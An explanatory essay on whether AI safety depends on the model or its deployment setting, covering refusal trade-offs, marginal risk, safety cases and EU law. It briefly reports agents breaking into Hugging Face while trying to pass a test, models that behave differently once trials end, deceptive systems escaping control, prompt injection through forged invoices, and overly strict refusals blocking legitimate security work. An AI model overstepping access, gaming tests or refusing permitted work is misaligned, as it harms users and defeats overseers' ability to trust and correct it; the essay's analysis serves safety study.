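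Trusilo and Danks hold developers partly responsible for foreseeable military uses. They suggest that developers put a digital watermark in a model's weights and set up ways to report its use in conflicts. A watermark could help identify a model found in a weapon system, but it would not alert the developer unless somebody examined that system.

Two firms that build on the same open model may soon have quite different systems, neither of which the original developer has tested. A customer may not know which model is inside the product. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in the original model, each firm would have to check whether its own version still had it.

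## Is safety a property of the model or of its setting?

The developer of an open model can test it before release but can't test the products that other firms will later build with it. A good test before release answers most questions about safety if safety is mainly a property of the model. If safety depends mainly on the setting, whoever deploys the model has to do most of the safety work.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningless unless they specify a context. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a consensus that the harm an action does depends on its context. The disagreement is over what this means for people who design safeguards.

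### The phishing email

A phishing email tempts its reader to open a malicious link or attachment. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive ones, tailored to a particular person from public information. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a project deadline. The danger lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. Their argument has four steps:

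1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually cannot see what that will be, and an attacker can hide it on purpose.
3. If an attacker and an honest user make the same request, the model must therefore help both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both costs too much when most such requests are honest, as requests for work emails are.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses can catch a phishing email whether a person or a program wrote it.

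The argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, so it would still hold if refusal training improved. A propagandist could ask a model that never wrote a false sentence for accurate summaries of news stories, then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

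*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes the same point about computers in general. It uses computer scientist Ed Felten's phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the hope of building a machine that can do everything except the bad things.

All four steps seem right for phishing. The fourth is the most likely to fail elsewhere, because how much people lose when everyone is refused varies so much from one kind of request to another.

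### When to refuse everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also count reproducing memorised copyrighted material as an exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off.

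That correction shows that a refusal can make sense even when the model cannot tell good requests from bad ones. Suppose a share *p* of requests are malicious, refusing one of those prevents harm worth *H*, and refusing an honest one loses a benefit worth *B*. Refusing them all does more good than harm if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Some invented figures illustrate how the answer can change:

| Request | Share malicious (*p*) | Harm prevented (*H*) | Benefit lost (*B*) | *pH* | (1 − *p*)*B* |
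|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive work email | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $1 | $0.10 | about $1 |
| Advice on growing cells in a lab | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $10 | $1 | about $10 |
| Steps to make a particular virus more contagious | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $1,000 | $100,000 | $999 |

Based on these figures, the model should answer the first two requests and refuse the third, even though the great majority of people who make the third are also honest.

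*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe's reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless. They can both be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about what one can judge from a model alone, while O'Keefe's is about where to intervene. For example, a childproof cap is a safety measure built into the bottle, even though the danger of the pills depends on who lives in the house.

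Developers already combine changes to the model with controls on its use. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five current safeguards. Two change the model, by filtering its training data and by training it further afterwards. Monitoring and access controls apply when people use it. The fifth, evaluation before release, helps developers choose the others.

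### Marginal risk

The *H* in the formula covers only the harm that a refusal would actually prevent. If the attacker can get equally good help from another model or a library, *H* is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the release of a whole model. They want assessors to measure its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, taking existing defences into account:

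marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

They had helped to develop a framework for this. Under that framework, open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to create intimate images without consent.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision about one model, but it can mislead over a series of releases. If each of ten models adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the total risk rises by 63%. For each model, an assessor should therefore also measure how much the total risk has risen since a fixed date.

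The essay also proposes a different use for red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave. It argues that because someone can always misuse a model, testers should instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside groups to lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible attack with its own model may discover a danger it cannot prevent.

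### Help with a biological weapon

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their argument to biology, noting that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet. A would-be attacker still has to obtain materials, grow the organism without killing it or getting infected, and spread it. Most questions that come up during this work concern ordinary biology, so a model guaranteed never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

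But a safeguard can be worth having even if it isn't certain to work. A few requests are so specific and dangerous that refusing them does little harm to honest users, and a developer can check the identities of the few researchers who need the answers and then give them access. O'Keefe's argument is stronger, at least for those requests.

Defences outside the model are still needed for the rest. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. These measures can also stop an attacker who never used AI, or who fine-tuned an open model until it no longer refused.

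### What newer models change

The second step of the phishing argument is weaker than it was in 2024. An agent asked to research the victim, write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords has information about the whole attack, while a chatbot asked for one email has none about the web page behind the link. A careful attacker can still divide the work between several agents or models. *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, points out that the harmful combination may exist only in the attacker's own code.

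A developer could tell the model more about its users, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that giving it extensive personal information creates new risks of leaks. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the text an agent reads doesn't contain the user's intent or the authority the agent has received. It recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and having software outside the model check each action, much as the shop's server enforces the refund limit. This can stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but it doesn't help when the attacker is the one granting that authority.

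The 2025 essay also calls refusal training extremely brittle and says this is unlikely to be fixable. That now looks too pessimistic for the best-protected models. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that”* (simeon_c, 2026) describes their resistance to jailbreaks as far beyond what any human mind could manage. The post also attributes a model's bad behavior around anything close to a forbidden subject to that resistance, though this is a conjecture from one incident.

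Strong refusals do obstruct legitimate work, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026 as a guarded counterpart to its Mythos model, security professionals who tried it for their work "rapidly hit a wall", according to two of them writing for the training organisation SANS. A request to find a flaw in a program can come from someone who wants to exploit it or from someone who wants to repair it.

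The finding of low marginal risk in cybersecurity is now the most outdated. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown software flaw found by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reports of such flaws numbered in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500. These figures don't measure attacks, and defenders can use the same models, but an assessor can no longer assume that a new model adds little to what attackers already have.

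In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They still prefer to strengthen those targets, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions give defenders little extra time. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. But a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital that used them to repair its systems, so limited early access and stronger defences work well together.

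### A model with aims of its own

The phishing argument assumes a malicious user who hides something from the model. It doesn't apply to a capable model that pursues its own aims wherever it runs, because then the bad intent comes from the model. That hazard would be a property of the model, but the risk would also depend on the setting, since a model with no tools and no readers could do little damage.

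Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay was mainly about misuse, but in 2025 they extended its argument to misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They expect organisations to try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, a robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before it ran anything important.

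One objection is that a deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect the model's internals and use several layers of protection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough without alignment, which means giving the model the right aims.

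The July 2026 incident offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested, so the expected order of harmless trials before serious responsibilities offered no protection. But Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped the intrusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. The agents' only goal was also to pass a test, which is far from seeking power in every setting. Three months earlier, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) had already urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a possible loss of control and not only as a tool for criminals.

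Restricting what a very capable AI is allowed to do may not make it safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss a proposal they had heard from senior people in AI, which was to use a superhumanly persuasive AI only to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. It would need no robots and no laboratory. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

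1. To persuade people who know its reputation and don't want to be manipulated, the AI would have to predict and steer human reactions in great detail.
2. The abilities this takes are general. An AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.
3. Developers grow an AI through training and do not design its parts, so they cannot confine those abilities to one use.
4. An AI that capable would notice that escaping its operators' control would serve its goals, whatever they are.

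The first three steps are plausible for the AI they describe. The fourth is more doubtful, because a system whose goals included staying within its instructions would have a reason not to escape.

Someone who expects AI to remain limited can reply that most valuable work doesn't require superhuman persuasion. The tool in Nairobi reduced clinicians' errors without it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they argue against plans to use AI to save the world from more dangerous AI. They say they have found no task that is both narrow enough to be safe and important enough for that purpose. They think an AI that only wrote mathematical proofs might be safe, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop another developer from building a dangerous system.

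Another reply is that a very capable system may be well behaved, just as people who can drive any car usually don't steal one. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" instead of love for humanity. If a system reliably complies with reasonable limits, its other abilities matter much less. But safety then depends heavily on the model's own dispositions. The view that a model's setting alone can make it safe becomes harder to defend as the model becomes more capable.

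### Joining upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the dispute as a gap between two professions. Developers of general models practise *upstream* safety, testing what a model can do and adding safeguards before anyone has chosen an application. Traditional safety engineers practise *downstream* safety, which assesses a particular product in its intended setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can use against frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

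Engineers have found it difficult to assess components without knowing how they will be used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, or one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing every arrangement is harder than analysing the one a manufacturer has chosen. A language model will be much harder to assess this way than a motor, because its list of possible uses is open-ended.

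Upstream results are also hard to interpret on their own. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while jailbreak success rates in tests can reach tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues point out that even rates this high may be acceptable, depending on the use.

They propose that upstream testers pass on the general ways a model goes wrong, such as distribution shift, and that downstream engineers work out what each would mean in their product. If a driverless car moves from France to Germany, for example, the engineers should ask whether the road signs have the same meanings and are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

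Engineers already have a method for such questions, the *hazard and operability study*, which uses guide words as prompts. A clinic could apply some of them to its letters:

| Guide word | What could go wrong in a letter |
|---|---|
| Omission | It leaves out an allergy |
| Commission | It includes a temperature that nobody recorded |
| Other than | It names the wrong drug |

The clinic can then ask how likely the model is to make each error and who would notice. McDermid and colleagues present the link between the two kinds of analysis as a research problem. It is still unclear how well the guide words would work for a system with such varied output.

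Safeguards can share faults, just as models do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a safety technique that fails 1% of the time. Adding a second technique with the same failure rate could cut the chance of both failing to 0.01% if they fail independently, but would make no difference if they always fail together. Because faults can be shared, McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of using one AI to confirm that another is safe, unless the two are different models trained on different data. They would combine the upstream and downstream evidence in a single safety case, with separate parts for the model and for the system around it.

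*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further by citing Roel Dobbe's criticism that people who treat safety as a property of an AI system confuse it with the model's reliability. The essay compares them to planners who blamed the floods after Hurricane Katrina on the levee alone, when weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. This is a good reason to look beyond the model, but the model's reliability still matters, just as New Orleans still needed a better levee.

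### Responsibility for foreseeable uses

If harm depends on both the model and the setting, the developer and the user may share the blame. Trusilo and Danks propose a test of foreseeable use, based on what a developer could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it did. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But suppose a machine will kill a stranger if you ever take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you knew nothing about the machine, you would cause the death without being to blame for it. Trusilo and Danks think military use of civilian AI is like throwing the rock, because developers can reasonably foresee it.

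A developer can reduce or even remove this responsibility by taking precautions. Besides watermarks and reporting, Trusilo and Danks recommend having both novices and experts try to use a system for harmful tasks. A developer might compare college students with experienced military commanders to see how far the system narrows the gap in their performance. The test would also need a group of students without the AI, to separate the system's contribution from what the students could already do.

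*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) counters that many eventual uses of general-purpose AI are hard or impossible to foresee, and describes a general reluctance to hold its creators liable for what others do with it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), warns that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make them. Howard would regulate risky applications instead. But developers still have to account for the uses they can foresee. *A Conceptual Model* notes that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even when the contract forbids it.

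In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a technology's other uses should excuse its harmful ones. They conclude that the appeal to generality is persuasive in some circumstances but not in others, and identify six factors that explain the difference.

The benefits and harms of refusing suggest that the excuse is strong for the phishing email, because the provider can't distinguish it from honest mail and email filters are better at stopping phishing. The excuse seems weaker for the most dangerous requests about viruses, which a provider can refuse with little harm to anyone. It hardly seems to apply to a model that pursues its own aims, since no user chose the harmful use.

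Even where developers have a strong excuse, someone has to pay for the email filters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a moral obligation to bear some of these costs because they profit from the beneficial uses of the same models.

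## What can tests in one setting establish about another?

When a clinic considers using a model that the developer has already tested thoroughly, the clinic has to decide how far to rely on the results. Even in the developer's own setting, a clean test record shows less than it seems to.

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses.

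*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds, without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest or other serious problem. By the rule of three, which the paper credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Testing for rare disasters takes far more trials. The invented chemical plant had one accident in ten million adjustments. Its owners would need 30 million adjustments without an accident to show by testing alone that the rate was no higher than that. At 10,000 adjustments a month, this would take 250 years.

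The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If a clinic's reviewers notice only half of the dangerous errors in its letters, and they find none in 3,000 letters, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors is 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

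Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. An evaluator might write 30 requests and reword each one 100 times. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, each group is equivalent to about two independent trials under the formula for correlated forecasters. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 60 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 5%.

The assumption of independence is even harder to justify for software. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that only a design change can remove. A system may therefore have no recorded failures only because its trials never included the conditions that trigger a fault,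 and those conditions could be present in a new setting from the first day.

### Getting it right every time

Testing a model on each question only once can make it look more consistent than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One prompt involves counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

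The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and with several tries they succeeded at least once in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the five scored 80.5%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

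Two models could both score 97% on a single try but fail in different ways. One might always fail on the same 3% of prompts and never on the rest, while the other might have a 3% chance of failing each time on any prompt. If each prompt were run four times, the first model would get 97% of them right every time, and the second only about 89%. Users can learn to avoid the prompts the first model fails on, but they can't do this with the second because it could fail on any prompt.

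The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each family starts from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that uses a model only for text should see fewer. But the results for variants matter to anyone planning to move a model to a new setting, because people there will word their requests differently even when the task is the same, and a model can get one wording right and another wrong. The exam covers only single exchanges, so it does not measure how such errors add up when an agent works through a long task.

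### A ceiling on errors after a move

For simple systems, mathematicians can put a limit on how badly a move could turn out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to sort a new user's. They proved that

error on new email ≤ error on old email + ½ × divergence + lowest combined error

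The *divergence* measures how different the old and new email look to filters of this type. Two such filters may disagree more often on one set of email than on the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates for any pair of filters. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which emails are spam, by training a program to tell the two sets apart. The better the program does, the larger the divergence.

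The *lowest combined error* is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new email that any single filter can achieve. It should be small if everyone agrees about what counts as spam. But if the new user hates newsletters that the others want to read, no single filter can suit them all, and the combined error will be large even if the old and new emails look alike.

Suppose the filter gets 2% of the old email wrong, half the divergence is 10%, and the best single filter would get 0.5% wrong on each set, a combined error of 1%. The original filter will then get at most 13% of the new email wrong, for these reasons:

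1. On the old email, the original filter is wrong 2% of the time and the best one 0.5%, so they disagree on at most 2.5% of messages.
2. On the new email, they can disagree on at most 10 percentage points more, which makes 12.5%.
3. The best filter is wrong on 0.5% of the new email, so the original one is wrong on at most 12.5% + 0.5% = 13%.

The 13% figure is an upper bound, which the original filter would reach only if it were wrong in every disagreement. Its actual error rate on the new email could be 2%, or lower if the new user's spam is easier to spot.

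The calculation also leaves out a term in the full theorem that accounts for the divergence being estimated from a sample. For a filter that gives a weight to each of 1,000 words, with a million emails from each setting, this term adds about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. That raises the ceiling to 81%, which is too high to be reassuring.

The theorem applies much less well to a language model than to a spam filter. The proof covers systems that choose between two labels, but a letter can contain many kinds of error. The proof also requires a limited class of possible models. Large neural networks are so flexible that they could probably tell clinical letters from meeting notes almost perfectly, which would bring half the divergence close to 100% and make the ceiling on error useless. Estimating the lowest combined error also requires correct answers from the new setting, and an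 evaluator who had enough of those could measure the model's error there directly.

The theorem is still a useful guide to what a clinic should investigate. The clinic should find out how its inputs differ from those in the original tests and whether an answer that was good in those tests would also be good in the clinic. Similar inputs are no help if what counts as a good answer differs between the two settings.

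### Adjusting for known differences

An evaluator who knows how two settings differ can often establish more than a ceiling. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when a researcher may apply an experiment's result to a new population, a property they call *transportability*. Roughly, a result carries over if the researcher knows which relevant factors differ and can measure and adjust for them.

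They were dissatisfied with a literature that mostly listed threats to such conclusions. They observed that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because warning of threats looks prudent, while stating the exact assumptions that would justify a conclusion invites criticism.

Their theory concerns the effects of treatments, but similar reasoning works for error rates. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of short letters and 5% of long ones. At a clinic where 80% of letters are short, the overall rate is

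0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

A hospital where only 30% of letters are short can predict its own rate before it uses the model:

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

The prediction assumes that the model does equally well on letters of the same length in both places, which the hospital can now check. If the hospital's long letters contain many unfamiliar drug names, the true error rate could be much higher than predicted.

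Adjusting for the wrong factor can make a prediction worse. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a case where two populations have the same ages but differ in how some other measurement depends on age. Similarly, suppose two clinics have identical patients, but one labels 20% of its letters "complex" and the other labels 50% that way. If the first clinic finds errors in 5% of complex letters and 1% of the rest, adjusting for the label would predict an error rate of 3% at the second clinic. The true rate would be 1.8% at both, because only the labels differ.

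Settings can also differ in a step between a treatment and its result. The advice tool in Nairobi could help only when clinicians acted on its advice. Managers elsewhere could observe how often their own staff act on such advice and use that rate to recalculate the benefit, as long as the clinicians who ignore advice are otherwise similar to those who follow it.

For more complicated cases, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the populations may differ. They then use a set of rules called the *do-calculus* to determine whether the available data are enough to transfer a result from one population to the other. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the question as whether the two populations' similarities override their differences. Sometimes the similarities do not, for example when an unmeasured difference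 acts directly on the outcome.

*“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a statistician's review of one of Pearl's later books, objects to the suggestion that such problems had seemed hopeless before. It correctly notes that statisticians could already adjust for differences between populations with methods such as poststratification, which reweights the results for each group as the hospital did with its letters. The diagrams are more useful for deciding what to adjust for, and the clinic that relied on labels would get that decision wrong.

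Neither method can adjust for a factor that nobody has thought of. Hospital staff might well think of letter length, but few people would have foreseen the garbled drug names in the AI scribe's notes. The wider a system's range of uses, the less likely an evaluator is to have listed every difference between settings.

### Writing down the conditions

Engineers often avoid the problem by limiting a safety claim to stated conditions, called the operational design domain, such as city streets for Waymo's cars in California. Khlaaf proposes extending this idea from vehicles to AI in general, including general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general-purpose model without stated conditions is intractable because it has too many applications, each with its own risks.

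Under this proposal, developers would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. Aviation works in a similar way, since regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no certificate for vehicles in general. For each use, an assessor would consider:

- the field of application;
- the people who use the system, supply its data or are affected by it;
- the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its interface;
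- characteristics such as race, age and disability;
- the assets at stake, including money and data.

The categories help assessors notice combinations. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program that detects skin cancer was trained on too few images of darker skin. It may miss cancers in patients with darker skin, and its average accuracy score would hardly reflect those errors.

Khlaaf also gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem, which suggests that intuition about which setting is harder is a poor substitute for evidence from each setting.

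Stated conditions protect people only if something keeps the system within them. A chatbot's developer can write that it is not for medical use, but users will still describe their symptoms to it. Limits on actions are easier to enforce, such as when a shop's server caps refunds. In this respect, an agent may be easier to confine than a chatbot, even though it can do more harm.

### Arguing that a system is safe

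*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. By that definition, anyone who reuses a safety case in a new setting must at least check which parts still hold.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. With safety cases, regulators set the goals, and those who build or run a system must show how they meet them. This approach suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can.

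An argument is necessary partly because tests alone can't establish very low risks. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest that a developer might have to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, direct evidence for this would take 3,000 such periods without a catastrophe. They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use instead, and a move can weaken each of them in a different way:

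| Argument | Claim | What could undermine it after a move |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | New tools or software that supply a missing ability |
| Control | Restrictions around the system would prevent a catastrophe | Restrictions that are missing or weaker in the new setting |
| Trustworthiness | The system would behave well even if it were able to do great harm | Unfamiliar inputs, or rare ones that the tests missed |
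| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Advisers that are less reliable about the new setting |

The argument that OpenAI's July 2026 tests of hacking ability were safe relied on control of the agents, and it failed when the agents reached the internet. An argument that a model is unable to cause harm should transfer best to other settings, because it already covers every realistic one. But it can't be made for the most capable models in the areas where they are dangerous.

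Clymer and colleagues also want safety cases to expire. Extending the period of use would require a new assessment. In the meantime, auditors would monitor the system and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

Their paper concentrates on catastrophes, while Habli and colleagues also try to cover everyday harms. They call their approach a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument. It has separate but connected parts for ethical trade-offs, the whole system in its setting, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. In one of their examples, a system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The clinical claim is that the system won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. This depends on a technical claim that training penalised such recommendations.

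This structure should make it easier to assess a system when it moves to a new setting. A hospital could reuse the developer's evidence about a general-purpose model and write its own argument about its records, staff and checks. It would still have to show that the developer's evidence applies to the system it uses, since the developer may have tested the model with different instructions or tools.

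Critics doubt that safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as an official review warned after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI developers risk repeating this mistake, which engineers call "paper safety". They criticise Clymer and others for concentrating on the decision to release a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

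Feakins and colleagues also respond to two criticisms of safety cases from within AI safety. Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers could stop testing once they have one persuasive case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is itself a way to collect evidence, and that evaluation of a safety-critical system always continues after release.

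This is a good answer about how safety cases ought to work, but Greenblatt's worry remains. The developer usually writes the case, wants to release the system, and starts from the conclusion that it is safe. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers also consider a *risk case*, which argues that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already rejected risk cases. But they also say risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so the Ministry's rejection is weak evidence against using both.

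### An email assistant that can make payments

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses an AI assistant to read incoming email and send replies. The firm's safety case includes a trial of 3,000 emails without a serious error and the argument that a bad reply is easy to correct. The firm now wants the assistant to pay suppliers' invoices as well, about 1,000 a month. It keeps the same model and gives the assistant permission to send payments.

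| Claim in the old safety case | After the change | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server stores messages securely | Survives | Nothing new |
| The assistant summarises emails accurately | Probably survives | Repeat some of the old tests with the payment tool connected |
| It ignores instructions that strangers plant in emails | Needs new evidence | Test it with forged invoices and altered bank details |
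| Staff notice serious errors | Needs new evidence | Measure how many wrong payments they catch |
| A mistake is cheap to correct | Fails | Limit how much a mistake can cost |
| The assistant cannot spend the firm's money | Fails | Show that it pays the right supplier the right amount, once |

The third claim needs new evidence even if the assistant resisted every planted instruction in the old tests. A fraudster had little to gain from a misleading reply but could gain much from a diverted payment, so attacks are likely to become more frequent and more skilful.

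The 3,000 emails can't be used to estimate a failure rate for payments, because none of them involved a payment. Even if the 0.1% limit did apply, the firm could face one wrong payment a month. That might be acceptable for a $50 stationery bill but not for a $50,000 invoice.

A staged trial would let the firm collect the missing evidence while little was at stake:

1. For three months, the assistant proposes payments but cannot send them. Staff pay the invoices as usual and compare. If all 3,000 proposals are correct and the errors would have been independent, the rule of three gives a limit of about 0.1% for this kind of invoice.
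2. The assistant sends a payment only after an employee approves it. Managers slip in some wrong payments to measure how many the employees catch.
3. The assistant pays up to $200 at a time without approval, but only to suppliers already on file. The firm's payment server enforces this, along with a total of $1,000 a day.
4. The firm raises the limits in steps, after reviewing the results each time.

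In the third stage, the firm can lose at most $1,000 a day even if one fault makes every payment wrong. This limit depends on the server, so the firm should test the server as carefully as the model.

Success at one stage is only partial evidence about the next. How a system handles small payments to familiar suppliers is weak evidence of how it will handle large invoices from new ones. A fraudster may not try to steal $200, or may wait until the system's payment limit rises. A model that can distinguish a trial from real use may also behave differently once the trial ends.

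The firm should therefore decide in advance on its *re-assessment triggers*, the changes that reopen the earlier judgement. The most important would be letting the assistant add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details, because the safety of the third stage depends heavily on the fixed list. A forged email could then redirect a payment without breaking any of the other rules. A new version of the model, a rise in the limits or a payment to the wrong account should also prompt a review, even if the law doesn't require one. If the only change is that a second office starts using the assistant, with the same suppliers, limits and kinds of invoice, a short check should be enough.

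## How does the law treat a system whose use can change?

Letting the firm's email assistant pay invoices sharply raised the risk, but in the European Union it would probably not change the assistant's legal class, because paying suppliers is not on the EU's lists of high-risk uses. If the firm instead asked the same assistant to rank job applicants, with no new tools or permissions, the firm would take on the duties of a company that makes a high-risk AI system.

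Lawmakers can base rules on a system's purpose or on the model inside it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does both, regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

### Classifying the use

The Act classifies a system mainly by its *intended purpose*, the use its provider states for it. The *provider* is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses one in its work. Evidence of the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents, not from how customers actually use the system.

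The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first depends on the product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent check before sale. The second depends on the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, unless it qualifies for an exemption for minor tasks.

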